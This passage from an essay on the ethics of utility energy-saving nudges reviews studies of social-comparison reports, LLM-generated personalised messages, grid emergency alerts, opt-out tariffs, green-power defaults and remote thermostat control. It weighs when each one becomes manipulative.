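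The way savings fade gives some idea of how the letters work. In an earlier working paper on 80,000 Minnesota households, Allcott found that savings from quarterly letters shrank between letters and recovered when the next one came. He suggests that the tips may not carry over from one season to another, but the pattern also fits a letter that acts largely as a reminder. Allcott and Rogers (2014) call this pattern "action and backsliding" in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*. In the 2012 working-paper version, they report that households' first efforts begin to decay in less than two weeks.

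These cycles become smaller as households receive more letters. When the utility stopped writing after two years, the saving shrank by only 10 to 20% a year, and households that kept receiving letters were still responding. If the letters had worked only by causing brief discomfort at the comparison, most of the saving should have disappeared soon after the last one. The slow decline suggests that many households had changed their habits or appliances, but it does not show whether they did so for reasons they would endorse.

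### What recipients notice, and what it costs them

People are poor judges of whether a comparison has influenced them. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues surveyed 810 Californians about why they saved energy. Respondents rated the fact that others were doing it as their least important reason, below protecting the environment, benefiting society and saving money. Yet their own reported efforts correlated much more strongly with how often they believed their neighbours saved energy (0.45) than with their beliefs about the environment (0.06) or money (0.03).

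A survey cannot show whether believing that others save electricity causes people to save it, since people who save may assume that others do too. The researchers therefore hung messages on doors in San Marcos. All the messages promoted the same four habits, such as using a fan instead of air conditioning, but they appealed to neighbours' behaviour, money, the environment or social responsibility, or gave no reason. Households that read about their neighbours used about 1.2 kWh a day less over the following month than the other households. When interviewers asked how much the message had motivated them, these households gave the lowest average rating of the five groups.

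Only 46 households with usable readings were in the neighbours group, and a month later the difference was no longer statistically significant. Each household also rated only the message it had received. Still, the result bears directly on the account of manipulation as hidden influence, because the message was in plain view but its readers did not recognise its effect on them. Nolan and colleagues suspect that the drop in use might have been smaller if readers had recognised it. Checking that calls for a disclosure test, in which researchers tell people how and why a message is meant to influence them and then measure how much of the effect remains. Nolan and colleagues left this test to future research.

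Kilowatt-hours saved also don't measure the burden a message places on the person who reads it. The economists Hunt Allcott and Judd Kessler studied this in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (2019). They sent households some introductory home energy reports, then had them choose between further reports and various sums of money, in a way that gave them no reason to misstate how much they valued the reports. Most recipients valued them, but a sizeable minority preferred not to receive them. The reports did more good than harm overall, but the usual method of evaluation, which counts a lower bill as pure gain and ignores the effort, discomfort and annoyance behind it, overstated the benefit by a factor of five.

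Shame is probably part of that cost. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (2022), by Luigi Butera and colleagues, estimates its monetary value. Their experiments publicised how much people exercised or gave to charity, and publicity made people do more of both. The best performers gained from the recognition, and the worst performers lost significantly. A home energy report is private, so the shame should be milder, but a report that gives heavy users a sad face still makes them feel ashamed and lets light users feel proud. Heavy users include large families and people who are at home all day because they are ill, so the shame may fall on households that can do little to cut their use.

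### Messages that a language model writes

A home energy report puts each household's figures into a fixed layout, but a language model can write messages without one. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how such messages affected the actual electricity use of 233 students in dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

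The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025. After four weeks of baseline readings, a chatbot on the messaging service WeChat wrote to each student once a week for five weeks. The researchers divided the students at random into three groups:

- 77 students received a link to a text report on their electricity and hot-water use, with recent trends and a comparison with other participants of the same gender and level of education.
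- 78 students received the same report as a picture.
- 78 students received the picture and three personalised additions: suggestions for saving, a short everyday scene in which to apply them, and an estimate of the saving in familiar terms.

To write the additions, the software used the student's background, recent consumption, earlier suggestions and any comments on them. It also used a psychological survey of five attitudes to conservation, including students' confidence in their ability to save, the results they expected from saving, and how much people nearby seemed to save. It summarised this information for each student and updated the summary weekly. It then searched a library that the researchers had compiled from 3,219 public documents, generated further ideas, and chose suggestions that seemed feasible, relevant and likely to save a good deal.

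A researcher checked every personalised suggestion against preset safety criteria before it was sent, without editing it, and none raised a concern. The model was also instructed not to suggest anything that might compromise safety, hygiene or ethical norms. The researcher's review was a real safeguard, but it covered at most 390 messages, and it would not necessarily catch a tip that was safe to follow but played on a student's insecurity. A utility that writes to 450,000 homes could not have a person read every message.

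The students gave written consent and were paid, but the researchers did not tell them until the end that there were different groups or what content they would receive. Trials commonly withhold such information, since students who knew it might have behaved differently. The result therefore describes people who could hardly have worked out which of their answers led to a given suggestion.

Students with personalised messages used 0.56 kWh less electricity per room per day than those with the text report (p = 0.014; if the messages made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in seventy trials). Their rooms averaged 2.03 kWh a day, against 2.58 for the text group and 2.53 for the picture group. Compared with the baseline, the personalised group saved 32.4%, the text group 14.1% and the picture group 16.0%. The gap opened in the first two weeks and then held steady.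 The personalised group also used 3.6 litres less hot water a day than the text group, but that difference could more easily be chance (p = 0.087), and it used almost the same amount as the picture group.

This looks very large next to the 2% from posted letters. But the trial was far smaller and ran for five weeks in one winter at one university, with students who had agreed to take part. The electricity analysis covered only 169 of the 233 students, because the rest had too many missing or invalid readings. The students copied their readings from a university website and sent them to the chatbot every day, which must have kept the subject on their minds. The meters measured whole rooms, so roommates' use counted too. The only evidence that the savings lasted is a survey three months later in which students described their own behaviour.

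The trial's most important limitation for the question of manipulation is that no group received ordinary tips. Reports with tailored suggestions worked better than reports without suggestions, but the trial cannot show whether the tailoring mattered, let alone the psychological answers, because a good standard list might have done as well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a package and cannot separate its parts.

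The content of the messages is somewhat reassuring. About 19% of the text in the personalised messages was about planning, compared with 0.4% in the ordinary reports, and about 16% was about particular appliances, compared with 4%. The ordinary reports consisted mostly of usage gaps and encouragement. Models of individual responses also predicted the largest effects among students who already cared more about conservation. Both findings fit the idea that the messages mainly helped willing people work out what to do. However, encouragement and references to the student's usage gap became more frequent over the five weeks, and a list of keywords cannot show whether readers took them as information or as pressure.

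The messages cost about US$8 per student to generate and saved about US$2 worth of electricity and hot water. Models have become much cheaper since, so price will probably not hold utilities back for long.

An earlier survey by the same group, *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy conservation* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2025), measured only intentions. It collected 1,515 responses from members of a university, who saw either no message, a mock-up of an ordinary usage report, or a mock-up with suggestions from a language model. Their average intention to conserve was 3.63, 3.79 and 3.93 out of 5 respectively. The Beijing trial is better evidence because it measured consumption, and people often fail to do what they intend. It also found a larger effect than a reader of the survey might have expected.

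The survey also found that respondents who saw the model's suggestions ranked them as the least important part of the message, although their intentions were the highest. The researchers say the suggestions may have worked without people being aware of it. Another possible explanation is that people rank the usage figures first because everything else depends on them. Along with the doorhanger study, this is a good reason for a utility not to rely on asking customers whether a message influenced them.

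### Appeals and alarms

When the grid is really short of power, a utility's message is more urgent than a weekly report. California's grid operator issues Flex Alerts, which ask everyone to use less electricity, usually between 4 and 9 p.m. The alerts advise people to cool the house beforehand and then set the thermostat to 78°F (about 26°C) or higher. Participation is voluntary and unpaid.

A heatwave in 2022 led to ten Flex Alerts in a row, from 31 August to 9 September. Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani (2025) studied the response in *Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies*, using data that owners of Ecobee smart thermostats had agreed to share. They compared 5,180 Californian homes that had no automatic demand response with 3,706 homes in four neighbouring states, before and during the alerts.

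Over the first six days, Californians responded to the ordinary appeals by raising their thermostats an average of only 0.04°F during the evening peak. The effect was about 0.1°F on the first two days and had vanished by the third. Anderson and colleagues attribute this partly to habituation, which means that people respond less to a signal as it repeats. Their other explanations are that many people may never have seen the appeals, which the operator spread mainly through social media and websites, and that the next days fell on a holiday weekend, when families were at home and wanted to be cool.

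On the seventh day, 6 September, the state sent an emergency alert to 27 million mobile phones at 5:48 p.m. It asked people to save energy until 9 p.m., warned that the power might otherwise be interrupted, and told them to "turn off or reduce nonessential power if health allows". Thermostat settings then rose by about 0.3°F on average during the peak, and the increase grew to around 0.5°F by the last day, with no sign of habituation. Households whose thermostats the utility adjusted automatically also reversed the adjustment less often.

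Half a degree is a small change, but it happened in millions of homes. The researchers estimate that cooling demand fell by almost 800 MW under the ordinary appeals and by more than 1,300 MW after the alert. These figures are less certain than the thermostat settings, because the average change in how long air conditioners ran at the peak was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The alert also differed from the earlier appeals in reach, official weight and wording. The results therefore don't show that fear caused the larger reduction, because many people may have first learned of the shortage from the alert.

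Anderson and colleagues treat an appeal as a psychological cost that discourages cooling much as a tax would. They estimate that the ten days of appeals cost households $3.5 million in lost comfort and produced a net benefit of $69.8 million, nearly all of it from avoided blackouts. The net benefit depends on how likely the blackouts were, though the researchers say it would remain substantial at a probability of 50%. They recommend saving phone alerts for critical conditions, because people may get used to the alerts as well.

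The alert pressed people to act, but the situation was urgent. Wholesale prices had come close to $2,000 per megawatt-hour, and outages had affected more than 70,000 customers during the evening peaks of 5 and 6 September. The alert gave the reason for the request, the action to take and the hour at which the request ended. It said that interruptions "may" occur, which was as much as anyone knew, and it excused people whose health would suffer. The concern it aroused seems to have fitted the facts, so on Noggle's 1996 account it was persuasion rather than manipulation.

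The exception for health matters because people can endanger themselves by saving energy. Research that Anderson and colleagues cite found that an energy-saving campaign in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident increased temperature-related deaths. An alarming message reaches conscientious and frightened people as well as careless ones, and even if it is true, it may lead an elderly person to switch off the air conditioning in a heatwave.

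Once households get used to ordinary appeals and stop responding, a utility is tempted to sound more alarmed, whether or not the grid is in more danger. It can resist this by tying each level of wording to a measurable state of the grid before the season starts, so that the urgency of a message depends on the forecast and not on how households responded the previous evening.

### When a message becomes manipulative

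A message can mislead a household about its neighbours' electricity use by inventing their figures or, more subtly, by using true figures from badly chosen homes. Suppose that a family uses 900 kWh in a month, that 100 similar homes average 850, and that the 20 of these that use the least average 500. It would be correct to tell the family that it used 80% more than its "efficient neighbours", but the family would be misled if it took those neighbours to be typical. A fair message would give both averages and describe the homes behind them.

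Even an honest comparison involves choices that decide who feels guilty. In the San Marcos experiment, a few heavy users pulled up the average, so 160 of the 287 homes that stayed in the study were below it. If Schultz and colleagues had used the median instead, about sixteen homes would have moved from the approved side to the disapproved one. They chose the mean because they thought residents would find it more meaningful, which is a respectable reason, but it would not have been respectable to choose whichever dividing line made more people cut back. The doorhangers in the later study told residents that 77% of their community often used fans instead of air conditioning. The figure was factual, but it came from a small number of local interviews about people's own habits, which people tend to describe generously.

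**An inflated saving.** Another of those doorhangers told residents that they could save up to $54 a month by using fans. At an illustrative price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, saving $54 would mean using 360 kWh less, while the average household in the study used about 430 kWh a month in total. A few homes with heavy air conditioning might have saved nearly that much, but most could not have. A claim worded with "up to" can be true and still lead people to expect far too much. The Beijing messages marked their estimates as approximate, which is better practice. When a language model produces a separate estimate for every home, errors are harder to find because outsiders no longer have one published figure to check.

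A utility may want lower demand because the grid is close to failing, because power is expensive that evening, or because it has sold the reduction to someone else. All of these reasons can be legitimate, but only the first justifies words like "emergency". If a customer gives up her air conditioning to prevent a blackout that nobody expected, she has acted on a false belief that the utility gave her, which is wrong on nearly every account of manipulation. False alarms also harm other people, because customers who recognise one are likely to take the next real one less seriously.

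Guilt aimed at anxious people is a harder case because every word of the message may be true. *Beyond clustering* (Karaliopoulos, Tsolas and colleagues, 2022) sorted 3,129 respondents to a European survey into six types of energy consumer and matched each type with suitable nudges. It proposed practical tips for people who were concerned but knew little about saving energy. For people "prone to social influence", whom it describes as more vulnerable to social norms, it proposed interventions that use social pressure and comparison. The researchers had not yet tested these nudges on actual energy use.

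The practical tips meet a need, but sending social pressure to the people most likely to yield to it targets their susceptibility. Some people sincerely value what their friends and neighbours think, so one could argue that a comparison gives them something they care about. This defence is plausible for a person who would still want the comparison after learning why she got it, but it fails for someone who complies out of a dread of disapproval that she wishes she did not have.

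Software could have used students' psychological answers in the Beijing trial to help them or to manipulate them. It could offer an easier first step to a student who doubts he can save anything, or exploit a student's worry about how he compares with others by showing him the comparison every week. A reviewer who read only the finished messages would probably approve both, so a check on manipulation has to cover what the system had recorded about each student and how it used that information.

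## Defaults and enrolment

A default takes effect when a customer does nothing, so it also affects people who never read a utility's messages. Utilities use defaults at two points. The first is enrolment, where a household is either left out unless it joins (opt-in) or included unless it leaves (opt-out). The second is during an event, when the thermostat setting goes up and stays up unless somebody in the house reverses it. The enrolment default matters more for consent, because people who don't know they are enrolled don't know there is anything to reverse.

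### Why defaults hold

Customers stay with a default for several reasons, and on reflection they would not stand by all of them.

Inattention is probably the most common reason customers stay with a default. A customer may leave a letter about a new tariff unopened because she is busy and electricity is a small part of her budget. If the tariff changes her bill by a dollar or two, she would probably agree that ignoring the letter was reasonable, since deciding whether to accept the tariff would have taken more effort than it was worth. She would not agree if the tariff cost her $50.

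A customer who stays enrolled out of inertia has noticed the letter and means to leave, but keeps putting it off. She stays against her better judgment, the kind of mistake that Noggle's 2025 account of manipulation describes.

People may also take a default as advice, assuming the utility chose the tariff because it suits most customers. If the utility did choose it for that reason, customers have a good reason to stay on it. If it chose the tariff to suit the grid and let customers think otherwise, they are relying on a false belief.

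Leaving a programme takes effort. A customer may sensibly stay if leaving would take a ten-minute phone call and save her three dollars, but she has no reason to approve of the ten minutes if the company could have made it one. The company controls this friction, meaning the time, steps or effort that a design adds to a choice.

*Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2017) reviews earlier research that links the reasons people keep a default to different kinds of choice. Inattention fits simple, unimportant choices, such as whether to receive marketing emails. People avoid the effort of deciding when a choice is complicated or stressful, as in health care, and they look for a recommendation when they have little experience. An electricity tariff is unimportant to most households, fairly complicated and unfamiliar, so all three reasons could apply.

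### The Sacramento experiment

The study examined a trial that the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, which serves about 530,000 homes in California, ran from 2011 to 2013. The utility tested two time-varying tariffs. On the ordinary tariff, a household paid 9.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 700 kWh a month and 17.7 cents after that. The time-of-use tariff charged 27 cents between 4 and 7 p.m. on summer weekdays. The critical peak tariff charged 75 cents in those hours, but only on twelve event days each summer, with at least a day's notice. At other times, both were about a cent cheaper than the ordinary tariff.

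The utility assigned households at random. It invited some to join one of the new tariffs, mailed them two packets, left a door hanger and, in April and May 2012, ran a telephone campaign. It told others that it would move them to a new tariff in June unless they declined, and sent them one packet and a reminder postcard. The printed materials were nearly identical, and households could leave with just a phone call, a text or an email. The utility expected about half of the second group to stay.

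The later version of the paper, by Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020), gives the results below. The reductions are kilowatt-hours per household in each peak hour of an event day, when homes would otherwise have used about 2.5 kWh.

| | Critical peak, opt-in | Critical peak, opt-out | Time-of-use, opt-in | Time-of-use, opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at the start | 20.1% | 96.0% | 19.3% | 97.9% |
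| Enrolled after two summers | 18.9% | 89.4% | 18.1% | 92.6% |
| Reduction per enrolled household | 0.658 | 0.330 | 0.480 | 0.136 |
| Reduction per household approached | 0.129 | 0.305 | 0.091 | 0.130 |

With the critical peak tariff, the opt-out default halved the average reduction per enrolled household but more than doubled the total. Out of 1,000 households that the utility approached, about 200 would have joined if asked, and together they cut about 130 kWh in each event hour. The default added about 760 more, whom Fowlie and colleagues call passive consumers. These households cut only 0.242 kWh each, or about 180 kWh together. The average fell because the combined reduction, a little over 300 kWh, was spread over 960 households instead of 200.

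Nobody can tell by looking at an enrolled household whether it would have joined on its own. The researchers could still estimate the passive consumers' response because random assignment gave both groups about the same share of willing joiners. The difference between the two groups' reductions, 0.176 kWh per household approached, must therefore come from the passive consumers. They made up a little over 70% of the sample across the two summers, so their average reduction was about 0.24 kWh per household (0.176 divided by that share).

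People who stayed on the critical peak price only because the utility had placed them there still cut their use by about a tenth in response to it. Their response grew from 0.186 kWh in the first summer to 0.310 in the second, while that of the willing joiners shrank from 0.714 to 0.588. Fowlie and colleagues suggest that acting on a price is easier than judging a tariff, since the utility reminded customers when prices would be high and everyone has dealt with a price rise before. Passive consumers responded much less to the time-of-use tariff, by about 0.05 kWh an hour on the same days.

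Using meter readings from the summer before the Sacramento trial, Fowlie and colleagues calculated what each household would have paid on the new tariffs without changing its habits. About half would have saved money on the critical peak tariff and a third on the time-of-use tariff. Customers' choices were almost unrelated to these figures. Of the households that left the critical peak tariff, 48% would have saved money on it.

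The effort of leaving doesn't explain this well, because the households with most to lose should then have been the most likely to call. The researchers estimated how burdensome a call would have to be to account for the choices, and the result was implausibly large. Inertia doesn't fit well either, because the 1 June deadline for the opt-in groups should have prompted the households with most to gain, but it made little difference. Inattention fits best, and it was arguably reasonable. By working out which tariff was cheaper on its existing habits, the average household would have gained only about $3 to $14 over the two summers, and at most about $31 if it also allowed for changes it would make to those habits.

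Fowlie and colleagues cannot rule out that customers also took the default as advice. Sacramento's utility is unusually well regarded, and they note that customers might be less likely to stay with the same default if they trusted their supplier less. A utility therefore relies on its reputation when it sets a default, and it owes a careful choice to customers who stay because they trust it.

The evidence on whether passive consumers would endorse their enrolment is encouraging but incomplete. At the end of the trial, almost 90% of survey respondents on the new tariffs were satisfied, compared with 80% on the ordinary one, and fewer than 7% disagreed that they wanted to stay. But the survey went only to households still enrolled, and only 26% of the opt-out households replied. After a reminder before the second summer, there was a statistically significant rise in households leaving the opt-out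 groups. Some people who had stayed through the first summer were apparently unaware of the tariff rather than content with it.

The default was also a bad choice for some households, which the averages don't show. About 5.6% of households stood to lose more than $50 over the trial on the critical peak tariff if they kept using electricity as before. Low-income customers responded less to the prices, so they had less chance of avoiding a loss by changing their use. The utility had excluded households in its medical assistance programmes, so the experiment cannot show how an opt-out tariff would affect people who depend on electrical equipment or cannot safely let the house get hot.

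The utility had much more to gain from the default than any household did. Passive consumers on the critical peak tariff saved about $3 a month. Fowlie and colleagues estimate that extending that tariff to all the utility's homes for ten years would net the utility $55.4 million with an opt-out default and $8.4 million with opt-in. With gains of that size, a utility could afford to guarantee that no household pays more than on the old tariff, as a small experiment in Los Alamos did. However, a household with that guarantee has less reason to cut its use.

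### Green electricity in Germany and Switzerland

The Sacramento default left most households about as well off as before, but a default can also cost people money for a public purpose. *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs* (Ebeling and Lotz, 2015) reports a randomised trial with nearly 42,000 German households that could buy electricity from entirely renewable sources. The green option cost roughly $21 a year extra, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices*. One group had to select the option, while the other found it already selected and had to deselect it if they did not want it. Pre-selection increased purchases roughly tenfold.

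These customers were buying a contract, so they were at least looking at the offer, unlike someone who never opens a letter. Some may have missed the pre-selected option. Others may have seen it and kept it because they thought $21 was a fair price for cleaner power, or because they felt awkward about rejecting it. Only those who thought the price was fair would clearly endorse the result, and the purchase figures cannot separate them from the rest. A disclosure test could help to tell these groups apart.

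Two larger Swiss field studies, whose abstract appears in Then Do Better's *Consumer green energy default choice is sticky*, covered more than 200,000 households and 8,000 businesses that were existing customers. When suppliers made renewable electricity the standard option, around 80% of each group stayed with it, and the effect was largely stable for at least four years. Customers' electricity use had only a weak effect on whether they stayed. If the surcharge is per kilowatt-hour, heavy users pay more for the same default, so the weak effect is another sign that customers were not weighing the cost very closely. It could also mean that they cared about renewable power and could afford it.

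Staying with the default for four years is therefore weak evidence of consent. It is stronger evidence if the bill shows the surcharge every month, because a customer who sees the cost and keeps paying it has had a fair chance to object.

### A sweepstakes in Texas

In June 2021 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, asked residents to use less electricity during a spell of high demand. Brandon English of Deer Park, near Houston, came home from work that week to find his house at 78°F (about 26°C). Someone had changed the thermostat remotely while his wife and three-month-old daughter were napping. "They woke up sweating," he told a local television station, and he worried that the baby could have become dehydrated. Vice's *Smart Thermostats Are Turning Down Air Conditioners During Heatwave* explains that the family had entered a sweepstakes without realising that this enrolled them in Smart Savers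 Texas. The software company EnergyHub ran the programme and could raise participants' thermostats by up to four degrees Fahrenheit during an energy-saving event. English left the programme as soon as he found out.

Karen Rogers, whose family has a home in Galveston, found in the thermostat's activity log that the utility had started a "saving event". In *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (KPRC 2, 2021), she said the family then seemed to use more electricity getting the house back to a comfortable temperature. The family opted out.

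EnergyHub replied that "every participant actively agrees to the terms" and can opt out of an event at any time. It said thermostat owners typically receive the offer from the manufacturer or service provider, in the thermostat's app or by email. Under the EnergyHub sweepstakes rules, only people who had already agreed to demand response events could enter the draw, though English remembered the sign-up as joining a sweepstakes.

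Both accounts could be true. Someone who taps a button under the offer of a prize actively agrees, and the terms may well have mentioned the thermostat. But the tap is good evidence of consent only if the person understood what it allowed. Fox 4's *Some smart thermostats adjusted remotely during ERCOT's call for conservation* told viewers that "while you might not remember, you gave permission", and reported a top prize of up to $5,000 towards an electricity bill. Some customers had probably read the terms and forgotten them, which is a different problem from never having understood them. A reminder at the start of each summer would deal with forgetting. But given what happened in Sacramento, a company that earns money from enrolled homes can expect a reminder to make some of them drop out.

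Customers also had little idea who was responsible. CenterPoint Energy, the local utility, told KPRC 2 that Texas law prevented it from offering programmes directly to households, so it worked through companies such as EnergyHub. A customer might accept an offer from a thermostat maker, hand control to EnergyHub and have the house warm up at CenterPoint's request. CenterPoint had called an event from 2 to 5 p.m. on 16 June, the same week as ERCOT's appeal, but described it as one of two routine tests a year. Households that put up with the heat that afternoon because they believed the grid was failing would have been partly mistaken about the reason for the event.

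E Source, an advisory firm for utilities, blames much of the surprise on how easy enrolment has become. In older programmes a technician had to fit a switch to the air conditioner, so nobody could join without noticing. The firm says it has seen many campaigns that lead with a free thermostat or other gift and gloss over the enrolment that comes with it. It advises utilities to describe the control plainly before people sign up, remind them every season and warn them before each event.

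Taxonomies of dark patterns name several ways of hiding a term behind a prize. A utility could check for this problem by telephoning a random sample of households a month after they enrol and asking who can change their thermostat, when and by how much. If most cannot answer, "actively agreed" means little more than that the utility recorded an enrolment. On the account of manipulation as hidden influence, an offer is manipulative if it wins enrolments only because people overlook the remote control, but a sweepstakes presented alongside a plain statement of that control is simply a small payment.

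EnergyHub's successor programme is better, at least as the company describes it. Participants must submit an application, and EnergyHub's *Power Savers Texas FAQ* says directly that they agree to let the company and their thermostat provider change their settings remotely at times of peak demand. It also says they can choose which events to take part in. Entry into the $5,000 sweepstakes is still automatic.

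### What happens when a utility simply asks

Companies are tempted to hide enrolment behind a prize partly because plain requests recruit so few people. Users TCP's *Encouraging customers to take up DR-enrolled smart thermostats* (2026) reports the results of a trial by Hydro One, Ontario's largest electricity distributor. The trial tested three messages for a programme that adjusts smart thermostats during demand-response events. The utility sent postcards to just over 100,000 customers in the areas where it most wanted to recruit, and a matching email to those who had supplied an email address. It randomly assigned each postcode a message about the financial reward, the environmental benefit or the thermostat's ease of use.

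About 0.07% of the households that got the message about money enrolled, or some 24 out of nearly 35,000. Among households sent no message, about 0.03% enrolled. The environmental message did no better than no message, and the difference between the ease-of-use message and no message was too small to distinguish from chance.

The comparison among the three messages is sound because Hydro One assigned them at random. The comparison with no message is weaker because the utility wanted to contact every customer in its priority areas, so it took its control group from other areas. The report's most striking figure, that the financial message worked 4.4 times as well as no message when an email accompanied the postcard, also compares customers who had given the utility an email address with a control group that included people who had not. Customers who had given an address may already be more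 interested in such offers.

Many recipients couldn't have joined because they lacked central air conditioning or a compatible thermostat. The programme was also in its second year, when the keenest households had probably joined already. These explanations are reasonable, but enrolment was still very low. In Sacramento, a trusted utility needed months of letters and calls to reach 20%.

The Ontario households that enrolled used 35% less electricity than non-participants in the first hour of an event and 20% less in the third, then 15 to 17% more in the two hours afterwards. They had chosen to join, so they may have differed from non-participants in ways that affect these figures. Even so, a programme manager with these results would see that the method works well in each home but the campaign recruits very few households. That makes it attractive to enrol people by default unless they opt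 out, or to advertise a prize with the terms underneath it. The lesson from the postcards is that customers want to know what they will be paid, so a utility could instead raise the reward and state it first.

### A default set by law

The UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require new home and workplace chargers in Britain to come with pre-set charging hours outside peak times, which the law defines as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. On first use, the charger must ask the owner to accept those hours, remove them or set others. The owner can change the hours later, or override them to charge at once.

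The Department for Transport's *Electric Vehicle Smart Charging* (2021) gives the government's reasons. Many people plug in when they get home, just as demand peaks. The government decided not to force owners to use smart charging, but it set a default because some of them would never look at the settings. It required the prompt so that the default would not confuse people. It also defined the peak hours instead of a single off-peak period, so that manufacturers could choose different starting times and cars would not all begin charging at once.

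This default relies on inattention as much as Sacramento's did, and the government said so publicly before it made the rule. Most owners have little reason to object, because a car parked overnight can usually charge as well at two in the morning as at six in the evening, and the later time is cheaper on many tariffs. A nurse who leaves for a night shift at nine would need to change the setting, and the charger prompts her about it on the first day. Manufacturers appear to have complied, reporting pre-set hours on 99% of the new models covered by the UK government's *Electric vehicle smart charging process evaluation*. In December 2025 the government proposed folding the regulations into wider rules for smart appliances, and the draft keeps the same peak hours.

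The regulations make an exception for chargers sold with a demand response agreement, under which a company adjusts the charging, although the owner must still be able to override it. In *Smart charge point regulations explained*, the manufacturer myenergi tells owners that, "in accordance with" the 2021 regulations, their device "will be enrolled" in demand response through a partner company. Owners normally get at least 24 hours' notice of an event and can opt out of it. A reader could easily conclude that the law requires the enrolment, although the government had said that it would not make consumers use the smart functions. An owner who accepts the default because she thinks it is compulsory has not really agreed to it.

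### A different default for each household

The Sacramento utility gave everyone in a group the same default, and the British rule applies to every new charger. A utility with hourly meter readings could instead let software choose a default for each home. Whether this is better or worse than a shared default depends on the goal the software is given.

Fowlie and colleagues' calculation shows that a household's electricity readings from the previous summer predict quite well whether it would save on a new tariff. Customers mostly don't do this calculation, but software could do it for all of them and switch only those likely to save. The default would then be close to what an attentive customer would have chosen, so customers would be right to treat it as advice.

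The utility has a financial reason not to move only the households that would save. It designed the Sacramento tariffs to bring in about the same revenue as the old tariff if customers joined whether or not they would save and kept using electricity as before. If it moved only those households, it would collect less and have to recover the difference elsewhere. It would also leave out homes that use a lot at the peak, when reducing use would help the grid most.

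Suppose the same software also predicts which households will leave. Two households would each pay $40 more on the new tariff, but one opens its post and the other never does. Software set to maximise enrolment, or load reduction with few complaints, would learn to keep the first on the old tariff and move the second. This could happen without anyone intending it, and customers would see nothing odd in the letter. The company would still be targeting susceptibility, because it would be selecting the second household for its inattention and not because the tariff suits it. People who are content to ignore a harmless letter would object to being charged for ignoring it.

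Personalisation also removes a protection that customers have when they share a default. Journalists, regulators and neighbours can argue about whether a shared setting is a good one, and the few attentive customers can complain on behalf of the rest. If attentive customers get good defaults and inattentive ones get bad defaults, the people best placed to object have no reason to complain about their own settings.

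A utility could restore some of that protection by writing down the rule that assigns defaults and telling each customer how it applied to her. For example, it could tell her, "Your readings from last summer suggest that you would save $30 on this tariff," which she could check against her next bill. A company that had chosen her because she seldom opens letters could not expect her to stay if it told her so.

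## Automatic control of devices and the right to override

Once a household has joined a programme that controls its devices, the utility can reduce the household's electricity use on a hot afternoon without persuading anyone. Whether the utility has treated the household fairly therefore depends mostly on what the customer agreed to when she joined and how easily she can override an adjustment while it is in effect.

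### How an event runs

American utilities have controlled home air conditioners since the 1970s. In *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty describe the early method, a one-way switch that turned the air conditioner off for part of each hour. A smart thermostat instead raises the target temperature by a few degrees. A central air conditioner might draw 3 kW, so cutting that by a third in 10,000 homes would lower demand by 10 MW.

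The Sacramento utility whose tariffs Fowlie and colleagues studied now runs a thermostat programme with more than 30,000 participants. The utility can call up to fifteen events between June and September, each lasting up to four hours, in emergencies or for economic reasons. Before an event, thermostats may pre-cool the house, which uses extra electricity while demand is lower. When the event starts, the setpoint rises and the air conditioner stops until the house has warmed to the new target, then runs less than usual. When the event ends, the old setpoint returns and the air conditioner runs hard to cool the house again. Customers can override the adjustments at any point. Each thermostat manufacturer controls the adjustments with its own algorithm, so the same event may affect neighbouring houses quite differently.

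The saving usually shrinks from hour to hour, partly because houses reach the new target and partly because some people get too hot and override. Sacramento's utility wanted a steady reduction, since planning rules count only a programme's weakest hour out of four, so it began to start some homes later than others. For one event in 2025 it chose the groups from past results, and a customer whose savings had stopped after two hours of an earlier event took part for only two hours. This is a good use of data about a household's limits, because the utility used it to ask less of that household.

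Bailey and colleagues describe several ways to refuse in the Canadian trial, which controlled water heaters and car chargers as well as thermostats. Before an event, households could withdraw all their devices with one button in the app. During it, they could withdraw a water heater or charger through the app or at the control box, and could turn a thermostat back up by hand. In the two hours after the event, these households used about 23% more electricity than usual, as tanks and rooms warmed up again.

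### Whether control influences anyone

On the accounts described earlier, manipulation works through a fault in someone's deliberation. A utility that raises a thermostat changes the temperature without influencing anyone's deliberation, so it does not manipulate the household. It can still interfere with a decision that belongs to the household, as a guest would if he turned down his host's heating without her permission. Because direct control replaces the household's choice, it is legitimate only if the household has agreed to it.

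That agreement has to cover the specific changes the programme makes. Someone who accepts two extra degrees on a few afternoons a year has not accepted six degrees twice a week. She has also agreed only for herself, though everyone at home feels the heat, including children, guests and tenants who never saw the enrolment screen. A programme that used a prize to distract her from the remote control when she enrolled manipulated her at that point, so it has no valid permission to control her thermostat, even if it changes the temperature only slightly.

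This argument overlooks that automatic control with an override also sets a default. The household may decide whether to reverse the change or never make a decision, and a company can influence that in the usual ways. In the economic model that Anderson and colleagues use for the California heatwave, a household changes its thermostat only when the benefit outweighs the bother. Automation moves the starting point from the household's own setting to the utility's, and they note that this can take advantage of inertia.

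An easy override limits how much worse off a utility can leave a household that has agreed to take part. Suppose an event earns a customer ten cents, which she loses if she overrides, and she would pay a dollar to avoid the trouble of overriding. It makes sense for her to put up with any discomfort she would pay less than $1.10 to avoid. Each event could therefore leave her almost a dollar worse off, fifteen times a summer, without her ever overriding one. If overriding took a single tap that she would pay five cents to avoid, she could lose at most five cents per event. A company that adds steps to the override raises this limit for its own benefit.

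Consent therefore determines whether the utility may adjust the device. The design of the override influences the household, so the accounts of manipulation apply to it directly.

### Effort and attention in the Canadian trial

Bailey and colleagues' comparison separates the effect of making it easier for households to act from the effect of removing the need to act. The app and central groups had identical equipment and differed only in whether the household or the utility operated it during events. The manual group had no such equipment. A comparison group had only a display of current use, with no events or rewards.

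| | Manual | App control | Central control |
|---|---|---|---|
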